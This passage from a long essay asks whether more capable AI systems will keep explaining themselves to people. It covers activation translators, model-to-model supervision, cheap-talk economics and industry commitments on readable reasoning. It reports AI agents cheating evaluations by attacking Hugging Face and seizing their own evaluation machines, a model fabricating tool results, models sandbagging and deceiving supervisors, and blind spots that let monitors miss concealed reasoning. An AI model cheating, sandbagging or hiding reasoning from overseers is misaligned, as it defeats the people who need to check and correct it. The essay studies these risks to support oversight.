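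That would be hard to explain if the description had nothing to do with the plan, but it is weaker evidence for the exact wording. Šekrst and Geld apply this point to the figures of 16% and 26% for how often Claude suspected a test. Anthropic showed that the measure fell when researchers made a test more realistic, but it would also have fallen if the pattern stood for stilted writing or the usual layout of a test rather than suspicion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could try a realistic message in stilted prose.

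Planted facts give researchers a known answer to check translations against. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, a small model had to look something up with a broken tool, and sometimes made up a result without admitting it. The researchers checked whether descriptions of the model's activations revealed the fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to show which translator was best.

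Their test of misleading hints is more discouraging. The model answered 31 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked. The mark was on the right answer in the first 30 and on a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers tested whether translators could reveal if the mark had caused the mistake. Translators got better at this early in training and then stopped improving, whatever the researchers changed. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

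The woman who wanted a van needs this kind of information, because she wants to know whether she would have got the loan if her spending had been different. To find out, the loan officer may do better to change the spending figures and rerun the bank's system than to ask a translator. Somebody has to suspect that spending matters before trying this, but nobody has to read a vector.

People can also compare several translators. Suppose two translators each add a particular false detail 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will add it only 1% of the time. If both were trained on the same summaries by Claude, they may share many errors, and their agreement is much weaker evidence. Checking an autoencoder's sentence against the J-lens is safer, because the lens is a fixed calculation, with no second model that could add false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found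 that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

This checking takes time, and even the translation takes a lot of computation. An autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each vector. At 300 tokens per vector, describing a 10,000-token conversation would take three million tokens for one layer alone. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring vectors so that one description could cover a stretch of text. This made invented results easier to find, because signs of them ran through the whole passage, but it hid secret words that showed up mainly in one spot.

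### Can we trust the translator?

A translator might also leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts after further training, so an oracle may fail to mention something present in the activation. A supervisor would see an ordinary answer with one subject missing. The translator in Anthropic's method is a copy of the model being studied, so if the original had learned to conceal something, the copy might conceal it too. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a sensible test would be to plant a secret in the original before copying it.

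People would need translators less if they could read a model's parts directly. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined in one mid-sized model have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. A person could know what each part does and still not understand the model, just as someone with a good Finnish dictionary may be unable to follow a Finnish contract.

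Some of what a vector holds may also be impossible to describe briefly. Anthropic's descriptions recover 60–80% of the variation in the vectors. The rest may be unimportant detail, or it may include things that would take pages to explain or that people have no concept for. We can't tell which from the score, because it measures only how closely the recovered numbers match the originals. Longer descriptions would capture more of the detail, but a supervisor with thousands of vectors to check would need more time to read them.

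### Passing the job down a line of models

A company could have a trusted older model interpret a newer one. People have had more time to test the older model, and it may have reasoned in readable English. Once the newer model had passed enough checks, it could interpret the next one, and so on.

Using one model to translate another looks feasible when the two differ only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on ordinary models, then used them on versions of those models that had acquired secrets through extra training. The oracles could read some of these secrets without retraining. But the altered models were very similar to the originals. A new generation, trained from scratch, represents things in its own way, so an older model would first have to learn to read its vectors, and people would have to check whether it had learned correctly.

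The scenario *AI 2027* describes how such a relay might break down. A fictional company uses a model called Agent-3 to supervise its successor, Agent-4. Agent-4's internal language becomes as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, and Agent-4 is also good at impressing its supervisor. Cruder tools give the researchers their warning by showing that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover. Agent-4 also does better on some safety problems when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back. The researchers have good reason to be suspicious but can't read Agent-4's plan. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company goes back to models that reason in English.

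This is a story, so it can't show how likely the breakdown is. But the risk it describes doesn't depend on any model turning hostile. If each model in a line passed on 90% of what mattered in its successor's reasoning, people would get about 59% after five models (0.9⁵), and they wouldn't know which parts were missing. The losses could be smaller if people also tested each new model directly, or larger if one generation were much more capable than the one before.

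Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced technology and its risks, accepts that machines could explain one another's messages to people but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. Experiments so far support both points. Translators have found secrets that other tools missed, but they have also produced confident nonsense. Such errors are much easier to catch while models still write some of their reasoning in English, because people can compare a translation with what the model wrote. A company that gave up the English because it had a good translator would lose one of its best ways to check that the translator still worked.

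## Would a more capable machine have reasons to go on talking to people?

People would depend less on translators if the most capable machines wanted to explain themselves. Their willingness to do so depends partly on what people can give or refuse them, and partly on what they care about. But a machine with a reason to talk to people may not have a reason to tell them the truth, just as a salesman has reason to talk to his customers but not always to be honest with them.

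### What talking costs and what it buys

Speaking English would cost a very capable machine almost nothing. A message of 300 words takes one of today's models about 400 forward passes, which it can finish in seconds. A machine that did all its reasoning in vectors could keep a small language model for dealing with people, much as a company keeps a press office. (Press officers don't always know what the directors are planning, which is a drawback of that arrangement.)

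Waiting for an answer is a bigger drawback, since a person may not reply until Monday. But a machine can run many copies of itself, so the others can keep working while one waits. The biggest drawback is probably that people can act on what they hear. If a system tells a company that it intends to move its work to another data centre, the company can forbid it.

People can give a machine a great deal. A system that wants to build a factory needs land, a grid connection and planning permission, and at present people grant all three. People also know things that nobody has written down, such as which valve in an old factory sticks in cold weather.

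A machine can sometimes get something people control without asking them for it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on an evaluation, and asking permission would have defeated that purpose. So people's control over something gives a machine a reason to talk to them only while asking for it is easier or safer than taking it.

A machine that cares about people has a different reason to talk. Two women may have the same cancer, and one wants to live as long as possible while the other wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in June. A machine can't work out from medical knowledge which treatment each of them would choose. It has to ask them, and it has to explain what the treatments do before they can give a sensible answer.

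A very capable machine might use a person's messages and medical records to predict how they would answer a question, perhaps better than their spouse could. That would weaken the reason to ask, but not remove it. Some people only find out what they want by talking it over, so there may be no answer to predict until they have talked. Many people would also mind if a machine chose for them, even if it chose well, and a machine that cared about them would have to take that into account.

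### Trading with ants

The researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects out of crops or carrying glue into cracks. She is disputing an argument sometimes made by people who worry about AI, that a superintelligent machine wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day. For $5 a day it could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, whereas a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

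People can't force ants to work for them, since they can only kill ants and take their crumbs. Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or what they would earn. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

In Conitzer's example, ants couldn't say what they wanted because they lacked the concepts, and people might similarly lack the concepts for dealing with a superintelligent machine. Grace replies that a simple trade needs very few concepts. Ants would gain a lot from understanding "go over there and we won't kill you".

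This is a good reply, but ants lack more than language. Grace herself says that an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Cleaning a cafeteria also takes some planning, for instance when somebody moves the tables. People can remember promises and plan, but a machine might still find that explaining a job to a person takes longer than doing it, as an adult can find when a small child helps with the cooking.

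Being able to communicate doesn't always lead to trade either. People communicate fairly well with dogs but don't bargain with them much. They breed dogs to be obedient and give them commands. Slave owners often shared a language with the people they enslaved, and used it largely to give orders. A common language makes trade possible, but a stronger party can also use it to control a weaker one.

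Economists argue that both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 surveys, while a person can produce one design or carry out five surveys. If the person spends an hour doing five surveys for the machine, the machine saves three minutes, in which it can produce five designs. It can keep three and give the person the other two, which would have taken the person two hours to make, so both are better off.

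The argument assumes that the machine has no better use for the resources that keep the person alive. If an hour's worth of that person's food, land and electricity could run a second machine for even three minutes, the first machine would gain more by taking them. Whether it could take them depends on laws, police and locks, and therefore on how much power people still have.

Grace accepts that AI systems will eventually have less use for people than people would have for ants that could talk. She doubts that this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while. That seems right, and it could matter a lot to people living then. But even a successful trade might need only a few simple messages. For example, a machine could tell people where to stand and what they would earn without telling them what it was building.

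### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. People steer institutions openly through elections and boycotts, but institutions' dependence on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

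"Rentier states" live largely on income such as oil revenue. A government that needs little tax from its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that got most of its money from taxing AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI systems also did the work of police officers and soldiers, there would be fewer people who could refuse an order.

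The same reasoning applies to explanations. A tax office that relies on millions of people to fill in their own forms has a reason to make those forms readable. The bank that turned down the woman's loan has to care whether she understands its letter, because she might complain or take her savings elsewhere. If households brought in 1% of the bank's business and AI companies the rest, the bank would lose very little by sending a worse letter, or none.

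This could happen without any machine planning it. A company that lets a person check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. Even if the people who run the companies would all prefer to keep checking, they might give it up one after another. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine AI systems that draft and interpret the law, and produce rules that favour "machine-compatibility over human understanding". Citizens would then need an AI system to tell them what the law was, much as they need lawyers now. This would be mediated retention. In the most extreme case, they describe a culture that operates mainly for and between AI systems.

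In a milder version, people might notice little wrong. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with new tools and wider audiences, but have little influence over the states they are part of. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. Machines might talk to people more than ever, as teachers, companions and storytellers, but hardly mention the decisions that shape people's lives.

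*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they share the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while institutions still needed many people, the motive to stay understandable would neither grow nor decline. Oil states also differ from one another. Norway has large oil revenues, but its government still answers to voters, probably because the country was a democracy long before it found oil. People might likewise secure a right to explanations while they still have bargaining power, and keep that right afterwards. Norway is only partly reassuring, though, because people still run its ministries, courts and army.

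Two works of fiction imagine minds that stop explaining themselves, though not out of hostility. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a computer to plan wars. It finds this dull and instead lectures scientists on the nature of humanity, simplifying its thoughts so they can follow. Eventually it falls silent, and nobody can work out why. In Ted Chiang's *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000), enhanced people called metahumans share their discoveries from brain to brain. Ordinary scientists receive only simplified accounts and spend their careers interpreting what the metahumans have written and built.

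These stories show that a more capable machine could stop talking to people with little ill will, though they can't show how likely that is. Golem needs nothing from its audience, and the metahumans have found a better way of talking to each other.

### How honest talk breaks down

Even a machine that needs people may tell them little. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained why in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They studied what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender, commit the sender to nothing and can't be checked.

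Suppose an AI system looks after a hospital's equipment. It knows what share of the hospital's repair fund it will need next year, a number x between 0 and 1. The hospital knows only that every share is equally likely. The hospital wants to grant exactly x, but the system wants a little more, x + b, because spare parts make its job easier. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the share it wanted.

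Exact reports can't work here. Let b be 1/20, or five percentage points. If the hospital believed every figure, a system that needed 30% would report 35%. If the hospital learned to subtract five points, the system would report 40%, and each larger correction would lead to a larger overstatement.

Vague reports can work. Suppose the system reports only that its need is "low", "medium" or "high", and the hospital grants the middle of the range each word stands for. The system will be honest as long as it gains nothing by using the next word up or down. This requires both grants to serve it equally well when its need falls exactly on the border between two ranges.

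Call that border t, the length of the range below it L, and the length of the range above it R. The two possible grants are t − L/2 and t + R/2. The system wants t + b, so it likes them equally only if t + b lies halfway between them:

t + b = [(t − L/2) + (t + R/2)] / 2

This simplifies to

R = L + 4b

Each range must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it, or 1/5 longer when b = 1/20. Three ranges have lengths L, L + 1/5 and L + 2/5, which must add up to 1, so L is 2/15. "Low" then covers needs from 0 to 2/15, "medium" from 2/15 to 7/15, and "high" everything above that. A fourth range is impossible because the extra lengths alone (1/5, 2/5 and 3/5) would add up to more than 1.

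A system that needs 10% of the fund would like 15%. It gets 6.7% if it reports "low" and 30% if it reports "medium". It does better to report "low", which is honest, because 6.7% is closer to 15% than 30% is. The categories are so broad that exaggerating would give it far more than it wants.

With only two ranges, 2L + 4b = 1. L must be positive, so no division works when b is 1/4 or more. The hospital then ignores whatever the system reports and grants half the fund. In general, N messages can work only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

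| How much more the sender wants (b) | Most messages that can carry meaning |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 22 |
| 1/100 | 7 |
| 1/20 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 2 |
| 1/4 or more | 1 (no information) |

The system needn't stop talking as b grows. It could submit a forty-page report with charts and a request for 31.64% of the fund, but a sensible hospital would still learn only that the need was medium. This is retention in form only, and it can happen even when the hospital understands every word.

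The system loses from this too. It wants only five points more than it needs, but the hospital's grants typically miss the true need by about 13 points. Its average loss is about seven times what it would be if it had to report the exact truth and the hospital knew it had to. A machine that wanted something from people could therefore have a selfish reason to make its reports checkable.

### Which assumptions matter?

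Much depends on whether the hospital can check the report. If the system can show invoices, it will want to do so when its need is very high. The hospital will then suspect that a system that shows none needs less, so one with a fairly high need will also want to show its invoices, and so on down the scale, until the hospital can learn something even from silence. But this works only for facts that the system can prove and the hospital can understand. A machine might want a new scanner for an honest reason that nobody at the hospital could follow.

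Repetition also helps, because the hospital can compare what the system requested this year with what it used, and trust it less next year if it exaggerated. This doesn't help with decisions that people make only once or whose results take decades to appear.

The model also assumes that the hospital knows how large b is, so the system leaves it badly informed but doesn't fool it on average. Real people often don't know what the other side wants, and a fluent, friendly machine may seem to have no goals of its own. If the hospital wrongly believed that b was zero, the system could ask for five points too much every year and get them. The danger is therefore false information if the listener is trusting, and no information if the listener is suspicious.

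The formula doesn't include intelligence, so a brilliant system can convey as little as a stupid one with the same b. But a more capable machine may be harder to check and better at hiding its goals, which would make the other conditions worse.

### What agents did with free messages

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which agents without any language tried to negotiate. The game resembled Facebook's, but the agents had private values for peppers, cherries and strawberries instead of books, hats and balls. In some runs they could send each other strings of symbols with no preset meaning, which they could use as a language. These messages were not binding ("cheap talk" in game theory), so an agent could send one thing and propose another.

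Some agents earned points only for their own share. Others were cooperative, so each earned the total of both shares. The table gives the pair's joint score as a percentage of the best possible score.

| Agents | No communication | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% |
| Cooperative | 95% | 99% |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, and one or the other took everything. The cooperative agents developed a code. Cao and colleagues trained a program that worked out the second agent's private values from the messages 81% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline without the messages. The figure for the first agent was only 26%, so apparently the second agent did the talking while the first listened.

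Selfish agents could use messages that had consequences. When they could also see each other's proposed divisions, which took effect if accepted, their joint score rose to 87%. They began with greedy offers and then compromised.

The results fit the theory, but not perfectly. The gain for cooperative agents was small, because they did well even without communicating. The selfish agents may also have failed to find a code that would have helped them both, since learning programs don't always find the best solution. Cao and colleagues suspect that the selfish agents would have done better in repeated games, where each could punish the other for misleading messages.

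Later results on this question are scarce. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes a 2019 study that also found plain cheap talk didn't help self-interested agents in social dilemmas, where everyone does worse if each looks after only itself. Cao and colleagues mention a 2018 result in which communication did help agents cooperate, but people had defined the messages in advance and built in their effects.

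A selfish future machine probably wouldn't stop communicating as these agents did. Those agents had to invent a language that their partner had no reason to trust. The Facebook negotiators were selfish too, but they had first learned from human conversations, and they kept talking and learned to feign interest in things they didn't want. Today's models have learned from far more human language, and most of their readers are used to believing much of what they read.

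### Training for high scores

In the model, the outcome depends on how far a machine's aims differ from those of the people it talks to. According to the introduction to Paul Christiano's lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, said in November 2026 that he thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

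The answer that scores highest is often the one that helps most. If a person asks for the sum of two numbers and can check it, only the right answer scores well. But a model that reports on whether a new chemical plant will be safe for thirty years can score well by sounding convincing. The difference between a convincing report and a true one then plays the role of b, and it is largest where people most need to rely on the report.

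A machine that wanted people's approval would have a strong reason to keep talking to them clearly and pleasantly. Christiano's warning is therefore mainly that communication might continue in form only. The problem could get worse if the machine found a way to set its own score, because it would no longer need to please a human judge. Christiano notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ended up in control of the computers that ran their own evaluation.

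Evidence suggests that this habit of seeking scores has limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, it would do such things if Anthropic told it that it was being graded and made the grader visible to it.

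This is good for people who just want advice, provided the model doesn't treat the conversation as a test. But inspectors, whose job is to find out what a model is really like, might get the least reliable answers, because they can't easily question a model without seeming to grade it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists some better outcomes, including one where a machine could get its reward and then not care about gaining more control. That would be much better than a takeover, but a machine with everything it wanted would still have no reason to answer questions.

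Christiano also predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on some AI systems to review others, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A reviewer that also wanted high scores would have its own bias. It might still help if developers rewarded it for finding faults, but they would have to be able to tell real faults from invented ones.

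### Which reasons would outlast human power?

If people could no longer pay a machine, refuse it permission or switch it off, it would have no need to bargain with them. It wouldn't need their good ratings either, unless it had come to want approval for its own sake. It might keep talking out of habit, but it would have no reason to stop the habit from fading. Both Grace's argument about trade and the threat of losing customers depend on people having something to offer or withhold.

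People can at least use such motives while they last. They can make payment depend on checks and refuse to give important jobs to systems that can't show their reasons. A machine with no interest in people's welfare might accept these terms and tell the truth wherever somebody could catch it lying.

Motives that come from the machine's values don't depend on people's power. A machine that wanted people to live as they wished would have to ask what they wished, even if they had no power over it. One that valued honesty would still tell them what it was doing. Golem talked to scientists for as long as they interested it, which is a weaker motive because interest can run out.

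It is hard to tell from conversation whether a machine has such values. A machine that cares about people and one that only wants their resources will both be polite and helpful as long as people control those resources. Better evidence would come from cases where honesty works against the machine's own interests, for example if it reported a fault that led the hospital to replace it. Even that isn't conclusive, since a clever machine might accept a small loss to gain trust that it could later use to get something larger. Developers can try to instil the right values, for instance with written rules about staying understandable, but they have the same difficulty judging whether they have succeeded.

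Caring about people might not be enough either. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors kept cancer diagnoses from their patients because they thought the truth would only make them miserable. A machine could likewise care a great deal about people and decide not to tell them things. To keep communicating fully with people, it would also have to value their ability to make their own decisions, including ones it expected to turn out badly.

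## Who decides whether new systems stay readable, and what holds them to it?

People still design AI systems, so for now a few companies decide whether the next ones reason in readable text. They don't have to ask anyone first. The public learned about the recurrent depth in OpenAI's Astra only after it was built, and only because somebody talked to a reporter. Customers, rivals and governments push these decisions in different directions.

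### What customers pay for

Competition gives developers a strong reason to keep answers readable, since hardly anyone would buy a model that answered a tax question with a list of numbers. The pressure to keep reasoning readable is much weaker, because OpenAI's customers, for example, normally see only summaries of a model's reasoning and are unlikely to notice if the original gets harder to follow.

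Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…*, reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best models, and that looped models have matched ordinary ones in some studies with 50% to 90% less computing. The SMELT comparison found much smaller savings in training, so a company shouldn't count on savings this large. Cheaper competitors add to the pressure to cut costs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* names several from China, Google and Meta that are capable enough for much of the same work.

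Kahn mentions that companies may also be tempted to keep part of a model's reasoning out of text because a rival can train its own model on the written reasoning of a better one. But a company can prevent much of this copying by hiding the text from customers, as OpenAI does, so the risk of copying is a weak reason to stop producing the text.

Developers also have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. Suppose an agent that books freight sends a container to Santiago in Chile instead of Santiago de Compostela in Spain. An engineer may find the mistake in a minute by reading the agent's notes, but without them would have to rerun the job with different addresses and guess at the cause. Researchers read reasoning to find faults in their own tests, such as a bug that makes a task impossible. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only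 ways to piece together what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that companies will give up too much readable reasoning because it benefits everyone else as well as the company that has it. If an unreadable model caused a disaster, most of the victims would be people with no stake in the company. Monitoring also takes up a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, and a less careful rival could use that computing power to train models.

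### Does the installed base protect English?

Existing software and habits can also hold back a change. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this effect in *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986). Some products, such as telephones, are worth more when other people have compatible ones. A better but incompatible product may fail because its first buyers would have nobody to use it with.

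Suppose ten firms have agents that deal with each other in English. Each firm gains 1 point for every other firm it can deal with, so each has 9. A new machine code is worth an extra 5 points to any firm that uses it. If all ten switched, each would have 14. But a firm that switched alone could no longer deal with the others and would have only 5, so no firm has a reason to switch first.

If three firms switch anyway, a fourth would get 5 + 3 = 8 by joining them and only 6 by staying with English, so it switches, and the others follow. A firm that couldn't switch would have nobody left to deal with. Farrell and Saloner showed that a market can keep an old standard for too long, or abandon one too quickly for the users who are tied to it.

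People would find it harder to abandon human language than any company would to replace its software. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep English wherever their systems communicate with people, and some reason to keep it between agents from different companies.

The analogy fails for reasoning, though. Both ends of a telephone call have to use the same standard, but a model can take a request in English, work on it in any form and answer in English. No customer's software depends on how many times a model runs its layers. AI systems can also rewrite old software to fit a new format, which makes switching much easier than it was in 1986. The installed base therefore mostly favours keeping the form of readable communication.

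### Why each company might drop it first

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep their model's reasoning readable. If both keep it readable, each earns 10. If only one drops readability, its model gets cheaper and the company takes 3 from its rival. If both drop it, neither has an advantage. Each company that drops it also lowers both companies' earnings by 2, because accidents become harder to prevent and the public trusts the whole industry less.

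| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 11 |
| A drops it | A earns 11, B earns 5 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B keeps readable reasoning, A earns 11 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 6 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. Each therefore does better by dropping it, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, they end up with 6 each, although both would prefer the 10 they would earn if both kept it.

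The numbers are invented, but the result depends only on a company taking more from its rival (3) than it loses through the extra risk it creates (2). Some people at OpenAI doubt that this will stay true. Micah Carroll, who works on the company's preparations for self-improving AI, expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. Mowshowitz thinks irresponsible developers will face it too, because nobody, including the company that made it, wants to use a system that has become unreliable.

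If unreliability cost a company that dropped readable reasoning another 2, dropping it would earn 9 when keeping it would earn 10, or 4 when keeping it would earn 5. Both companies would then keep it without any agreement. This would be the best solution, since nobody would have to enforce it. But the costs might appear only after a company had rebuilt everything around the new design.

### What inspections and penalties change

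A penalty can do the same job. If inspectors catch a company with probability q and fine it F, dropping readable reasoning costs it qF on average. Keeping it pays if

qF > 3 − 2

If inspectors always catch the company, any fine above 1 is enough. If they catch it one time in four, the fine has to be more than 4.

Inspections can help even without fines if the companies expect to compete for many generations of models. Each can promise to keep its reasoning readable for as long as the other does. A company that secretly breaks the promise earns 11 per generation until its rival finds out and does the same, and 6 from then on. Say it values each generation δ times as much as the one before, and its secret lasts n generations. Its average payoff, weighted in this way, is

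11(1 − δⁿ) + 6δⁿ

If δⁿ is at least 1/5, this is no better than the 10 the company gets by keeping its promise. With δ = 0.8, the promise holds if the rival would find out within seven generations, and with δ = 0.5, within two. If δ is below 0.2, the promise fails even if the rival would find out after one generation. A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race has a very low δ, so it has little reason to keep its word.

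Companies also need to know when a rival has not cheated, because in the table, a company that wrongly believes its rival has dropped readable reasoning will drop it too. The leak about Astra could have had this effect. Many researchers at first took it to mean that OpenAI had given up on readable reasoning, and Pachocki said he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar methods.

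The policy analyst Dean Ball compared the argument over Astra to people guessing at a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants a law that sends independent experts into AI companies to examine their choice of architecture and report on it to the government and the public.

An inspector with a model's code can easily calculate its depth, but finding out how much the model leaves out of its reasoning takes longer. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

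### What developers have promised

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Pachocki and Kokotajlo, who would argue about Astra a year later. They recommended that developers design good tests of monitorability, publish the results in each model's safety report, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. They also said that a developer releasing a model whose architecture made its reasoning unreadable should explain that choice in the report.

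The researchers stopped short of asking anyone to preserve readable reasoning in every circumstance. They thought that training which corrects a model's reasoning might make it much safer, and that a firm commitment to readability could rule out such training. They also wrote as individuals, so their recommendations didn't bind their employers.

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, issued a brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum went further on architecture, recommending designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, at least until people can learn as much by reading activations. It also recommended against training reasoning to "look nice".

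Both recommendations start with "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override them. This exception is big because it covers the cases where companies are tempted to drop readable reasoning, when the alternative is cheaper or more capable. In the Forum's example, a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. A company would find it much harder to turn down a large improvement.

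In March 2026 Korbak, Carroll and colleagues announced that OpenAI would report how well its leading models can control their written reasoning and how well monitors can use it. They also restated the company's commitment not to train that reasoning directly. OpenAI did publish the promised results for Astra, although they were unfavorable.

In the Astra safety report, OpenAI goes further and promises not to accept "further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that it left the limit undefined. The Stack also quotes a condition, that the limit applies only "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning other evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The condition is reasonable in principle, because better evidence would make readable reasoning less important, but OpenAI would decide whether the evidence was good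 enough.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a further decline, but people outside OpenAI can't tell whether it broke the promise. They could if the promise specified a test and a minimum score, for example that a monitor reading only the reasoning must score at least 0.6 on the tests OpenAI has already published.

Google DeepMind has treated readable reasoning as something to use while it lasts, more than something it has promised to keep. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it proposed automatically monitoring a model's chain of thought to defend against early signs of scheming. It accepted that it would need other defences once models could reason in ways that people can't monitor.

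### Rules written for the models

Anthropic also instructs the model itself. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, it describes how Claude should think and behave, and asks Claude not to lie about its reasoning or pursue hidden aims. It also asks Claude to judge messages to and from other agents by whether the people in charge would approve of them if they fully understood them.

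An agent that planned to cheat on an evaluation would fail this test, but one that called reviewers "cold hands" would probably pass, because a supervisor who understood the phrase would not object to it. So the test discourages secrecy but does less to prevent drift in the agent's language. A stricter version would require that the supervisor be able to understand the message without help.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells models to be honest with users and, by default, to treat instructions in tool outputs or quoted documents as information, not orders. The second rule makes it harder for one agent to take control of another with a planted message, but an agent could follow it and still write in a code that no person can read.

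Stricter rules could also have a drawback. If Pachocki is right that supervising a model's messages affects its reasoning, training agents to write clearly to each other could make their private reasoning less revealing.

### What the law requires

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the European Union's code of practice has turned the researchers' 2025 recommendation into a reporting requirement. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each of those models. The report outlines the model's architecture and capabilities and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It must also cover anything that could affect how well safety measures work. The code gives the example of a chain of thought that has become less legible to people.

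A developer that signs the code has to tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning gets harder to read, but the code doesn't forbid the change. Signing is voluntary, though a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The code makes it more likely that somebody finds out about a loss of readability, but it provides a penalty only if the AI Office decides that the loss has left the risks too high.

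The Stack notes that the Act also requires systems in high-risk uses to keep logs so that people can monitor the risks. This wouldn't guarantee that anyone could understand the logs, since they could be full of activation vectors.

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

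None of the Accord's four commitments mentions readable reasoning. A company whose model reasoned entirely in vectors could keep all four if it found another way to monitor the model. But an auditor who had to judge whether that monitoring worked might well conclude that it didn't, so the Accord could protect readable reasoning indirectly. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

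According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They could be more specific by including a monitorability test in those standards.

The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for the industry, which may matter more than the four commitments. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. Someone could make the same complaint about an agreement to keep reasoning readable at extra cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government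 for a narrow exemption for safety talks. It isn't clear whether the Accord provides one.

### A standard, a law or neither?

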